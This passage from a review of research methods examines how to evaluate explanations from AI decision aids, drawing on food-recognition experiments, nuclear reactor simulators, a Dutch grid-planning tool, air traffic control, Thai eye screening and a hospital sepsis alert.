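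A developer who asked participants in the decision task which explanation they liked would therefore have picked the one with which people missed more errors. Oddly, participants in the less realistic task preferred the safer explanation. That was probably luck, but it means a realistic task is of little help if researchers measure only what people like.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the difference too. When the AI was right, people were correct 78% of the time with example plates and 81% with ingredients, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For an AI that is right three times in four, overall accuracy would be about 74% with example plates and 73% with ingredients. If the three-point gap is real, overall accuracy would be higher with ingredients for any AI that errs less than one time in six, even though people would still accept more of its wrong answers.

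Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the results. People in the prediction task had to study the explanations, and found the lists of ingredients more demanding. In the decision task, people could skip the lists and accept the AI's answer. They may also have thought an AI was more competent if its explanation took more thought.

A third study weakly supports this suspicion. Eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them look more closely, but the group, mostly graduate students, was too small to rule out that they just had different tastes. The controllers who watched the Bluebird agents also thought aloud, so they may have paid more attention to the highlighted traffic than they would at work.

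The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less certain, because the tasks differed in more than the question. People in the prediction task knew the true answer and did not see the AI's answer. The decision task was more realistic than the prediction task, but people's answers had no consequences, and those without the AI were right only 46% of the time, about as often as by flipping a coin. Controllers know far more about traffic than these participants knew about their task, so the study can't show which kind of explanation would suit controllers.

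### Prediction as a minimum requirement

Baer and colleagues accept that people who can predict an AI may not make better decisions with it. They still defend the prediction task as a minimum requirement, because they think an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it does not help people predict the AI in a controlled setting where they cannot rely on prior knowledge.

Their heat-map experiment was a careful test of this kind. Before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis, and decided that a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, would be large enough to matter. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

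| Overlap of heat map with the truth | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would predict 50% of the answers correctly. With the perfect heat map, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% correctly, while at 70% and 55% overlap nobody got above 75%. The errors nearly eliminated the group of people who worked out what the AI was doing, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

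A questionnaire would have given a much weaker warning. Among participants whose heat map had 55% overlap, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had the perfect heat map.

The argument for a minimum requirement is convincing when an explanation is meant to help people anticipate the AI, but it fits the food experiments poorly if treated as a general rule. When the AI was wrong, people shown example plates predicted its answer only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Yet people who used the same kind of explanation to make decisions rejected 63% of the wrong answers.

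One of the simulated errors shows how this can happen. The AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example plates were of fries. Anyone who knows what churros look like can see the mistake and ignore the AI's answer, but still be unable to predict its answer for the next plate. Similarly, a controller can use an air traffic advisory's target separation of 7 miles to judge the current turn, but it is little help in predicting what the aid will propose for the next conflict.

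Baer and colleagues limit their argument to settings where people have no prior knowledge, but controllers have a great deal. Practice also matters, since an explanation that people cannot use after 20 examples might make sense after 200. Failing a prediction test is therefore a good reason to investigate an explanation, but not always a reason to drop it. Passing is also not a good basis for choosing between two explanations, since the two in the food experiments tied.

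### Students and operators on the same simulator

The food experiments changed the question but kept the same kind of participant. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University in South Korea have instead given the same tasks to students and professional reactor operators. Their Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) aims to estimate how often operators make mistakes. It uses data from students and simple simulators to supplement the scarce data from licensed operators in full-scope simulators.

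The simple simulator is Rancor, the reactor microworld mentioned earlier. Its screen has an overview with alarms and the most important readings, a diagram of the pipes, pumps and valves, and a panel of buttons and sliders. It uses a simplified model of how heat and water move through a small reactor. Participants follow paper procedures that the researchers adapted from those of a real type of plant.

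*Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 operators from Korean plants, who had between 3 and 36 years of experience, with 20 nuclear engineering students. Each participant worked through three routine scenarios, such as starting up the reactor, and three faults, such as a failed pump or a ruptured steam generator tube.

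| Average result | Students | Operators | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (higher is heavier) | 4.15 | 3.12 | yes |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation | 18.2 | 20.2 | yes |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 9 | 6 | yes, just |
| Seconds per task | 5.15 | 4.79 | no |
| Eye fixations per task | 4.63 | 4.50 | no |
| Control actions per task | 0.36 | 0.36 | no |

Park and colleagues suggest that experience affects thinking more than it affects basic abilities such as noticing an alarm or switching on a pump. But the similar average times for operators and students are misleading, because they hide two opposite differences that largely cancel out. Operators took longer per task than students in routine scenarios (6.2 seconds against 5.6), and the overall averages imply that they were faster when something went wrong (about 3.4 seconds against 4.7). Eye fixations followed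 the same pattern, so researchers who looked only at the averages would have concluded that students were good substitutes for operators on both measures.

Students and operators also looked at different parts of the screen. During routine scenarios, operators concentrated on the core temperature, while students also spent a lot of time on the control rod positions and the power controls. If a developer put an explanation next to the power controls, students might read it but operators might miss it.

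Students who reported a heavier workload made more errors (a correlation of 0.49), but among operators the correlation was weak (0.17) and could have been due to chance. If an explanation reduces students' workload and errors, these results therefore give developers little reason to expect the same benefit for operators. However, operators also made fewer errors than students, which makes any link harder to detect.

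### A more complex reactor

The programme then compared Rancor with the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute modelled on a 900-megawatt plant. This simulator has more systems, a more complicated screen and harder tasks than Rancor, but is much simpler than a full-scope simulator.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance*, set the results of the 20 operators who had used Rancor beside those of 16 others who used the Compact Nuclear Simulator. Operators took longer per task and made more errors in the more complex simulator. Workload ratings appeared to be the same in both, until the researchers separated the scenarios:

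| Average workload rating | Rancor | Compact Nuclear Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine scenarios | 3.20 | 2.25 |
| Faults | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| Average of the two | 3.12 | 3.13 |

Faults were no more demanding than routine work in Rancor but far more demanding in the Compact Nuclear Simulator. Operators may need explanations most when something has gone wrong, and a paragraph they can easily read during a Rancor fault may be too much to read in a simulator with more demanding faults.

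Self-rated awareness was also higher in the more complex simulator, mainly in routine scenarios. People are unlikely to understand a complicated plant better than a simple one, so the questionnaire may reflect how engaged or confident they felt.

Each simulator in the comparison had different operators and scenarios. For example, operators brought Rancor from zero to full power but the Compact Nuclear Simulator only from 2% to 50%. Some of the differences in results may therefore come from the people or the scenarios rather than the simulators' complexity.

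### Students who practised

Students improve with practice, which makes the gap between them and operators hard to pin down. In Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), *An Experimental Investigation of Students’ Learning Effects*, 16 students from the same department used Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart. The table compares them with the earlier groups:

| | Earlier students | New students, session 1 | New students, session 4 | Operators |
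|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 9 | 23.6 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Seconds per task | 5.15 | 9.20 | 6.49 | 4.78 |
| Self-rated awareness | 18.2 | 28.9 | 33.6 | 20.2 |
| Workload rating | 4.15 | 2.89 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

By the fourth session, the students made about as few errors as the operators but were still slower. However, the operators had not had four sessions. They were using an unfamiliar simulator after two hours of training and would probably have improved with practice too.

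The new students rated their awareness much higher than the operators rated theirs, whereas the earlier students had rated theirs lower than the operators did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new students were overconfident. They may have been, but the earlier students had taken similar courses and did not show the same overconfidence. The results for workload and awareness depended heavily on which students took part, so neither group gives a reliable estimate of how students in general differ from operators.

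### Inferring full-scope results from students

Park and colleagues eventually want to estimate how operators would perform in a full-scope simulator from data on students in simple ones. They plan to measure the gaps between students and operators, between the two simple simulators, and between simple and full-scope simulators, and then adjust the student data for all three. If each gap were a fixed ratio, the calculation would be:

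full-scope operator error rate = student error rate in Rancor × (operators ÷ students) × (Compact Nuclear Simulator ÷ Rancor) × (full-scope ÷ Compact Nuclear Simulator)

The results so far suggest that a fixed ratio will not work for estimating operators' error rates from students'. In the original comparison, operators made 6 errors per 1,000 tasks and students made 9, a ratio of two-thirds. Applying this ratio to the new students' results gives an estimate for operators in Rancor of 15.7 errors per 1,000 tasks based on the first session and 4.5 based on the fourth. The operators' actual rate was about 6.

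The gap between Rancor and full-scope simulators varies even more. Park and colleagues compared their error rates with those in HuREX, a Korean collection of data from full-scope simulators:

| Share of opportunities with an error | Full-scope operators | Operators in Rancor | Students in Rancor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a simple control action | 1.23% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Failing to move to the right step of a procedure | 5.63% | 0.92% | 0.20% |
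| Taking a wrong action in dynamic control | 0.85% | 34.9% | 50.0% |

To get from the figures for operators in Rancor to the full-scope rates, we would have to correct in opposite directions, multiplying the first figure by about 8 and dividing the last by about 41. The last gap may be smaller, since the paper's own counts for full-scope operators (9 errors in 556 opportunities) give a rate of 1.6%, but the direction of the correction would be the same.

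Across the task types that both simulators include, operators made errors about 0.4% of the time in the full-scope data and 0.6% in Rancor. These overall rates look fairly close only because Rancor produces too few errors of some kinds and too many of others.

Some of the extra errors may come from how people treat a simulator on a laptop. Most of the wrong actions in Rancor were rule violations. For example, two students and an operator went on to the next step of a start-up before the reactor had reached the required 20%. People who skip ahead in a procedure because nothing is at stake may also accept an advisory without checking it.

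Ulrich (2022), who developed Rancor, writes in *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* that it is unreasonable to expect error rates to match, but hopes that researchers will learn to predict the differences. Park and colleagues are considering using a complexity score for each task to connect the two kinds of data. This is more promising than a single ratio because it would allow different corrections for different tasks.

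### Using the reactor results for explanations

The SHEEP studies measured how people operated a simulated plant. None of them involved AI or explanations, so they cannot show whether an explanation that helps students would also help operators.

Another difference is that the programme mainly aims to measure the basic error rate for each kind of task, while a developer of explanations needs to know how much an explanation changes that rate. The programme is less concerned with such changes, whether they come from stress, experience or a better display. A simulator could give the wrong error rate but correctly show that an explanation halves errors, or give the right error rate but the wrong effect.

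The studies do suggest which tests are safest to do with students. In one of Ulrich's examples, developers were designing a display for diverting steam from a reactor to a nearby factory, such as a hydrogen plant. Licensed operators tried an early version, and students then tried it in Rancor. Both groups reported similar usability problems. After fixing these, the developers tested the display with operators in 15 full-scope simulator runs that included faults.

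This order would also suit tests of explanations. Students can find a label that is too small, a confusing colour or a button that is easy to miss, since they see much as operators do, but they cannot judge whether the reason for an advisory is good. Ulrich also warns that experts need to check the design before students see it; otherwise there is no basis for trusting the student results.

Another of Ulrich's examples, like the food experiments, casts doubt on relying on preferences. Staff at a reactor company looked at still images of Rancor in four graphic styles. They preferred the basic style but read the three-dimensional one fastest and most accurately.

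Other nuclear researchers have been more confident about using students. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 operators on the same touchscreen simulator at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission facility. They had simplified the plant and its procedures so that students would experience the same kind and level of workload as experts. They found no significant differences between the groups in scores on a standard workload questionnaire, heart rate or brain activity. They concluded that students can be trained to serve as models of expert operators.

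This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The study had only 18 operators, so it could have missed differences large enough to matter. The operators also reported lower demands in several respects on a second questionnaire. To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and then rule out anything larger. Baer and colleagues did this when they compared 55% with 70% overlap and could rule out a loss of 10 points.

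Even if the workloads were equal, students would not necessarily be suitable for testing explanations, because the researchers matched the workload by making the task easier, which also leaves less to explain. For example, an operator in a real emergency may need to know why an aid ruled out a second pump, but a simplified plant may not have a second pump.

### The same people in both settings

The comparisons of reactor simulators used different people in each simulator, which makes it hard to separate the simulator's effect from differences between individuals. Driving researchers often avoid this problem by testing the same people on the road and in a simulator, as Veldstra and colleagues did with the cannabis drug. The drug slowed reactions in both settings, but the lower dose slowed them by only 0.12 seconds in the simulator, compared with 0.95 seconds on the road. The simulator therefore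 had relative validity but not absolute validity, and some of the simulators in the systematic review had neither.

A similar experiment for air traffic control would have the same controllers use two explanations in a microworld and in a full-scope simulator. The order would have to vary, so that practice in one did not favour the other.

### When no correction factor works

Suppose a team has two explanations for its advisories. Explanation A is a sentence that says which aircraft is in conflict and how the turn solves the problem. Explanation B is only the target separation. The team tests both with students in a microworld, and later with controllers in a full-scope simulator. These invented figures show how many of 100 wrong advisories each group accepts:

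| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, microworld | 30 | 40 | A |
| Controllers, full-scope simulator | 20 | 10 | B |

Results could reverse between students and controllers if students need the sentence to understand the conflict, while controllers see the conflict at once and lose time reading. In ARTIMATION, four of the ten students but none of the experts chose a more detailed display. This difference makes a reversal plausible, though it concerned preferences rather than errors.

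If the team had only the student data, it would choose A, and controllers would accept twice as many wrong advisories as they would with B. Scaling the student results would not help either. Suppose the team tests A with controllers, finds that they accept two-thirds as many wrong advisories as students do, and applies this ratio to B. It would predict that controllers accept about 27 wrong advisories with B, when the true figure is 10, so A would still appear better.

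No other single factor would do better, because multiplying 30 and 40 by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Subtracting the same amount from both does too. To reverse the order, the team would need a separate correction for each explanation, which it could find only by testing both with controllers. Recruiting more students would make the team more certain of the wrong choice.

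Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor, here the explanation, depends on another. We cannot tell whether it depends on the people or the simulator, because the team changed both. A small additional test with controllers in the microworld could separate the two. If the controllers accept 24 wrong advisories with A and 12 with B, the difference between students and controllers probably caused the reversal. The team could then keep using the cheap microworld to choose between explanations, as long as it recruited controllers. If they accept 24 with A and 33 with B, the difference between simulators is the more likely cause, and the team would need to use the full-scope simulator to choose.

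## Decision aids observed in working control rooms and clinics

Some AI decision aids are already in use, so researchers can watch people use them with real power lines and patients. They can see things that simulator tests tend to miss, such as a slow internet connection or a tip from a colleague. Observation is much worse than simulator testing for judging whether an explanation helps, because everyone in a control room usually sees the same display, which leaves no comparison group.

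### How GridOptions makes and shows its plans

GridOptions helps the Dutch grid operator TenneT deal with congestion, when more power would flow through a line than it can safely carry. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. In a substation, lines meet at metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler separates the lines into two groups, so power takes different routes through the grid. This is much cheaper than paying a power station to produce less.

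A plan specifies how the substations connect their lines at each time of the day. The method for finding plans has five steps:

1. A fast, approximate calculation estimates the load on the lines for every permitted configuration and every time of day, both with all equipment working and after the failure of any single component.
2. A filter selects configurations that stay within safe limits for long periods.
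3. A search finds the best sequences of configurations, trading off line loads against the amount and complexity of switching. It runs many times with different weights on these goals.
4. The program groups similar plans and picks 20 to 30 that are good in different ways.
5. The power-flow software that operators already use recalculates the loads for these plans more accurately.

The weights matter because no plan is best at everything. In a simplified, made-up example where lower scores are better, plan A switches nothing and has a peak load of 98%, while plan B switches twice and has a peak load of 85%. If each switch counts as 5 percentage points of load, B scores 95 to A's 98, so B is better. If each switch counts as 10 points, B scores 105 and A is better. GridOptions therefore shows both kinds of plan and lets the operator choose.

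The operator sees a table with the highest line load at each hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above warning levels. From there, the operator can view the loads on individual lines and drawings of the switches to change. According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

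Leyli-abadi and colleagues regard this easy comparison of advantages and disadvantages as a form of explainability. It shows what each plan would achieve, but not how the search found it. The expected results are probably more useful to an operator, who can check the predicted loads but has little reason to care about the search. The main gap is that the tool does not show how uncertain its predictions are. If the forecast of solar power is wrong, a plan with no red cells could still overload a line.

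### An evaluation with all eight users

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions in the control room with the eight senior operators who made up its entire user group. The operators worked through 11 small tasks with the tool and filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance. Three later came back for freer tasks and for questionnaires on workload and usability.

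| Measure | Operators | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |

Four operators finished every task without help, two had questions only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. This is good evidence that the operators could navigate the tool, and testing the entire user group is a strength.

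The scores for usability and workload deserve less weight. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done very well in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were easy. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation could give different results.

The trust score is hard to interpret because the questionnaire covered general confidence in AI decision aids as well as acceptance of this one. The operators had little experience with AI and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. Moderate trust could be right for a new tool, or too high if the tool's plans often fail.

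GridOptions offers several plans partly to prevent operators from relying on it too much or too little. The evaluation could not show whether this works, because it had no comparison group and included no situations in which the tool's plans were poor. One reason to doubt that it does is that, in the sepsis experiment with a real model, doctors who saw several options made optimal decisions about as often as doctors with no advice.

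The researchers could test whether the full table helps operators notice a bad plan by using past days on which the forecast was wrong. If each of the eight operators chose plans for 20 such days, there would be 160 decisions to analyse. Operators could see the full table for half the days and only the recommended switching actions for the other half.

### What changed on the way to the control room

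Research environments such as Grid2Op come with their own data and simulator. For GridOptions, TenneT required real grid models, its operational forecasts and results from the power-flow software that operators already used. Operators could then check a plan against a familiar source. But the forecasts are usually flawed, so Viebahn, Kop and colleagues want to evaluate plans afterwards against what happened on the grid.

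The developers also had to abandon generating new plans every day, because the full calculation took too long and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans each evening before they could safely use one. The first deployed version instead used a fixed shortlist of plans. The software recalculated the loads for these plans every day, while the developers updated the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

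This change probably improved operators' understanding as much as any feature of the display. An operator who has seen the same plan on 20 evenings knows what it does. In the evaluation, operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to change. A test that presents a new plan in every trial would miss this kind of learning and might make the drawings seem more important than they are. However, a fixed list may not include the best plan for an unusual day.

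The time available also differs between control rooms. TenneT's operators could wait about an hour because they analysed the next day's grid in the evening. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that the manual search for new configurations typically takes around 45 minutes in Germany, and that Belgian operators try to finish in under 30. The original calculation would be too slow for either. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) add that forecasts become more certain closer to the moment of action, but operators then have less time. An operator planning a day ahead needs to know how a plan would perform if the weather changed, while an operator handling an overload needs one plan that works immediately.

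Operators also have to divide their attention between GridOptions and other tools. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. Each had six screens and a shared wall of displays, and combined information from alarms, weather maps, electricity prices and maintenance schedules. During an overload, operators sometimes looked only at the bars showing how heavily lines were loaded. GridOptions was a separate tool, and the three operators who rated its usability were least positive about how well it was integrated.

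The designers fitted GridOptions to operators' habits where they could. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators as mostly looking for solutions by hand and checking them in a simulator. GridOptions compares its plans with ones that operators already know, draws substations in the style of their existing software, and marks switches that nobody can operate remotely. But according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, operators cannot enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. Adding this feature would be valuable, because Koster observed that operators consulted GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement.

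Koster also observed a clear failure of explanation at TenneT, whose forecasting tools showed where congestion would occur but not why. When an overload appeared that no forecast had shown, a senior operator isolated part of the grid as a stopgap, then had to compare forecasts with live data across several systems to find the cause. A better forecast might have prevented the surprise, but even with the same forecast, a list of its assumptions about weather, production and maintenance could have shortened the search.

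Poor interfaces seem to be common in this field. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, reviewed tools for reconfiguring grids and found that their interfaces were not developed enough for control rooms.

### How controllers learn when to doubt a tool

Operators can learn a lot about a tool that its display does not show. For *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers in two British air traffic operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions with 12 controllers, lasting an hour on average, and with instructors at a training college. The controllers already had software that predicts conflicts and had learned that it was more reliable in some situations than in others. Procter and Rouncefield call these differences "trust contours".

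One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", so controllers had to become good at picking out the real ones. Another estimated that a tool was right 90% of the time, and knew when to be cautious from having "been caught out here before". Both controllers' trust varied with the situation, so a questionnaire could not capture it as a single level. A controller may reasonably trust the same tool completely for level aircraft and hardly at all for climbing ones.

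Much of this knowledge comes from colleagues. British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shift pattern, and they exchange tips about shortcuts and weaknesses. Different watches use the same tools in different ways. If an experimenter recruited all participants from one watch, the results might partly reflect that watch's habits.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers decide whether to believe a tool. Controllers draw on their own or a colleague's experience of unusual cases and their understanding of how the tool works. When in doubt, they compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

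Most experiments give participants little chance to learn when an aid is wrong. The MAHALO controllers received 18 advisories each. If one advisory in ten were wrong, at random, a controller would have a 15% chance of seeing no errors and a 73% chance of seeing two or fewer. That is rarely enough to learn which situations cause the errors, and the controller cannot ask a colleague who has used the aid for a year. An explanation might therefore look more useful in an experiment than it would after months of use, because it supplies knowledge that experienced users already have.

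Experimenters could reproduce some of this experience by telling one group where the aid tends to fail, as a colleague would. If that group caught as many wrong advisories without explanations as another group did with them, a good briefing might be able to replace the explanation.

Procter and Rouncefield argue that an AI tool need not be perfectly reliable as long as controllers can recognise when to doubt it. That is plausible, but their evidence is mainly about how controllers describe and practise their work. They did not count how often controllers dismissed real warnings or trusted false ones. It may also be harder for controllers to learn when to doubt an AI tool than when to doubt their existing software. That software predicts conflicts from the instructions they have given to aircraft, so they can understand roughly why it goes wrong. If developers retrained an AI tool, it could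 start making errors in different situations, and controllers who had learned when to doubt it would then be cautious at the wrong times.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An aid can also fail before anyone has a chance to doubt its advice. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google system in 11 Thai clinics through observation and interviews with nurses. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the eye.

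Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist. Results for eyes that looked normal typically came back one to two weeks after a nurse sent a batch. The AI could give a result immediately. Some nurses also hoped to learn from it, or to use it to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

The developers set the system to reject poor images because guessing from a blurred photograph would be risky. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020) reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because nurses were working fast and often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added further delays. One nurse said that a clinic had managed to screen only 10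 patients in two hours.

A laboratory test that uses only good photographs could overstate how many patients will get a correct result. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients, and the system rejects the photographs of 21 and correctly assesses 95% of the rest. The test would show 95% accuracy, but only 75 of the 100 patients would get a correct result.

The problem was largely in the workflow, and the researchers could reduce it without changing the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that they amended the study's protocol so that specialists reviewed rejected images and medical records before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients, also suggests that the model itself worked well, with 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. But a comment in *The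 Lancet Digital Health*, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that slow connections and problems with cameras and operators still had no validated solutions.

Explaining diagnoses better would not have helped patients whose images the system rejected, because it gave them no diagnosis. Explaining why an image was rejected might have helped. For example, if the display had shown that the left side of the image was too dark, the nurse could have adjusted the lamp or the camera and tried again.

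### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

The main problem with one American sepsis alert was its model. Epic, which makes hospital records software, released the alert's first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the alert against patient records from the University of Michigan's hospital.

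The area under the curve (AUC) of a sepsis model is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model's AUC in the study was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays, and the model missed two-thirds of these cases while generating alerts for 18% of all patients.

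In 1,000 stays, that means about 70 patients with sepsis, of whom the model would flag 23 and miss 47. It would also flag about 157 patients without sepsis. Even perfect explanations could not have helped the 47 missed patients, because the model raised no alert for them. At best, explanations could have helped doctors dismiss the 157 false alarms sooner.

Epic's own figures were better, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was not clinically meaningful. Later evidence is closer to the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with more than 900,000 cases and reports an AUC of 0.65, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83.

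Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Range across the four sites | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
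| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged visits in which the patient developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new model is clearly better, but at least 74% of flagged visits were still false alarms. An explanation could be more useful than with the first version, since there are more true alerts to recognise. For example, a doctor who learned that an alert was mainly due to a fast heart rate might know that the patient had just been walking.

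A faithful explanation can also reveal a flaw in the model. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. If an explanation had listed antibiotics as the main reason for an alert, the doctor who had ordered them would have learned nothing new, having already suspected an infection. Developers who saw many such explanations would have had reason to suspect that the model was partly following doctors' own judgement.

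People who move between hospitals could misread the risk score unless they relearn what it means at each one. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

### Do clinicians look at the explanations?

Recent studies report more on what clinicians think of explanations than on whether they read them. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) is a partial exception. It tested an aid called AICare with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, and used screen recordings to analyse what some of them did. Junior clinicians rated the charts of a patient's changing risk and the factors behind it especially highly, but they interacted with the aid less than senior clinicians did. For example, they paged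 through lists less often.

A high rating is therefore a poor guide to how actively people explore an aid. The recordings cannot show how much people read, since someone can study a chart without clicking on anything. They also come from a user study rather than routine care. AICare did not significantly change overall task time. The study compared work with and without the aid, so it could not isolate the effect of the charts.

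In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior nurse said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Even if that is true, junior staff may explore the explanations less, perhaps because they do not know what to look for.

Time pressure could further reduce the use of explanations. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes breast cancer screening in which AI cut radiologists' workload by about 44%, mainly by filtering out low-risk cases. The review warns that errors may go unchecked if staff treat explanations as secondary to the prediction. This concern is reasonable, but it does not show how often radiologists skipped the explanations.

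*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric decision aid because it explained its reasoning and because its recommendations "never surprised" them. The ship's officers' own plans also generally matched their assistant's. In both cases, this agreement makes it unclear what the explanations contributed.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) summarises a study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while using a sepsis aid. The researchers identified four patterns in how clinicians treated the aid's advice: ignoring it, negotiating with it, considering it or relying on it. A complete log of clicks might show that a clinician opened an explanation and then changed a dose, but it would not show whether the explanation was the reason.

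### Why use is not evidence of benefit

People choose when to open an explanation, and they probably do so more often in difficult cases. This can make a helpful explanation look harmful. In the following made-up example, doctors respond to 1,000 alerts:

| Correct decisions | Opened the explanation | Did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 76 of 80 (95%) | 684 of 720 (95%) |
| Hard cases | 72 of 120 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
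| All cases | 148 of 200 (74%) | 724 of 800 (90.5%) |

Doctors who opened the explanation did better in hard cases than doctors who did not. They did much worse overall because most of the cases in which they opened it were hard.

Separating easy from hard cases helps only if researchers can tell which is which. Even then, doctors who open explanations may be more careful than their colleagues and would have made better decisions anyway. Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces explanations has a similar problem, because the model, the staff or the patients may change at the same time. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers need to give otherwise similar users the same advice with and without the explanation.

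In one experiment included in the survey of clinical aids, 63 clinicians saw an aid's results alone, with a chart of the factors behind them, or with the chart and a clinical explanation. They were working on written cases rather than treating patients. Field studies that compare an aid with and without explanations appear to be very rare. The GridOptions evaluation did not make this comparison, nor did the studies of the Thai screening system and the sepsis alert.

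Usage data can be more informative when usage is low. If doctors open the explanation for only 2 alerts in 100, its content cannot have improved the other 98 decisions. It could still have affected them if doctors accepted the advice more readily because they knew an explanation was available.

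## Checking the simulator against the operation

Developers can rarely tell from field observation what an explanation contributed to a decision, so they will continue to rely on simulators and need to know how closely a simulator matches the operation. Project Bluebird has published detailed checks of how the aircraft in its digital twin fly and how well its agents control them, but it has much less evidence about whether the agents' explanations work.

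### A digital twin and a trainee's exam

The twin represents the high-altitude airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. Pepper, Keane and colleagues built it from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). The records include radar positions about every six seconds, controllers' instructions, flight plans and weather. A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate. In those sectors, an agent or a person controls the aircraft and the twin calculates how they fly. Elsewhere, aircraft follow their recorded paths. The traffic entering a sector is therefore realistic, but aircraft still in neighbouring sectors cannot react to what the agent does unless someone controls those sectors too.

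*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Bluebird's researchers, argues that after more than five decades of research on automation, academic versions of air traffic control still differ fundamentally from the job because researchers simplify the task to suit their technology. The grid world with one aircraft is an extreme example. The paper also calls this mismatch a major cause of the slow progress towards automation, but does not test that claim. Pepper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, instead say the most significant barrier to operational use is the need for extremely high assurance.

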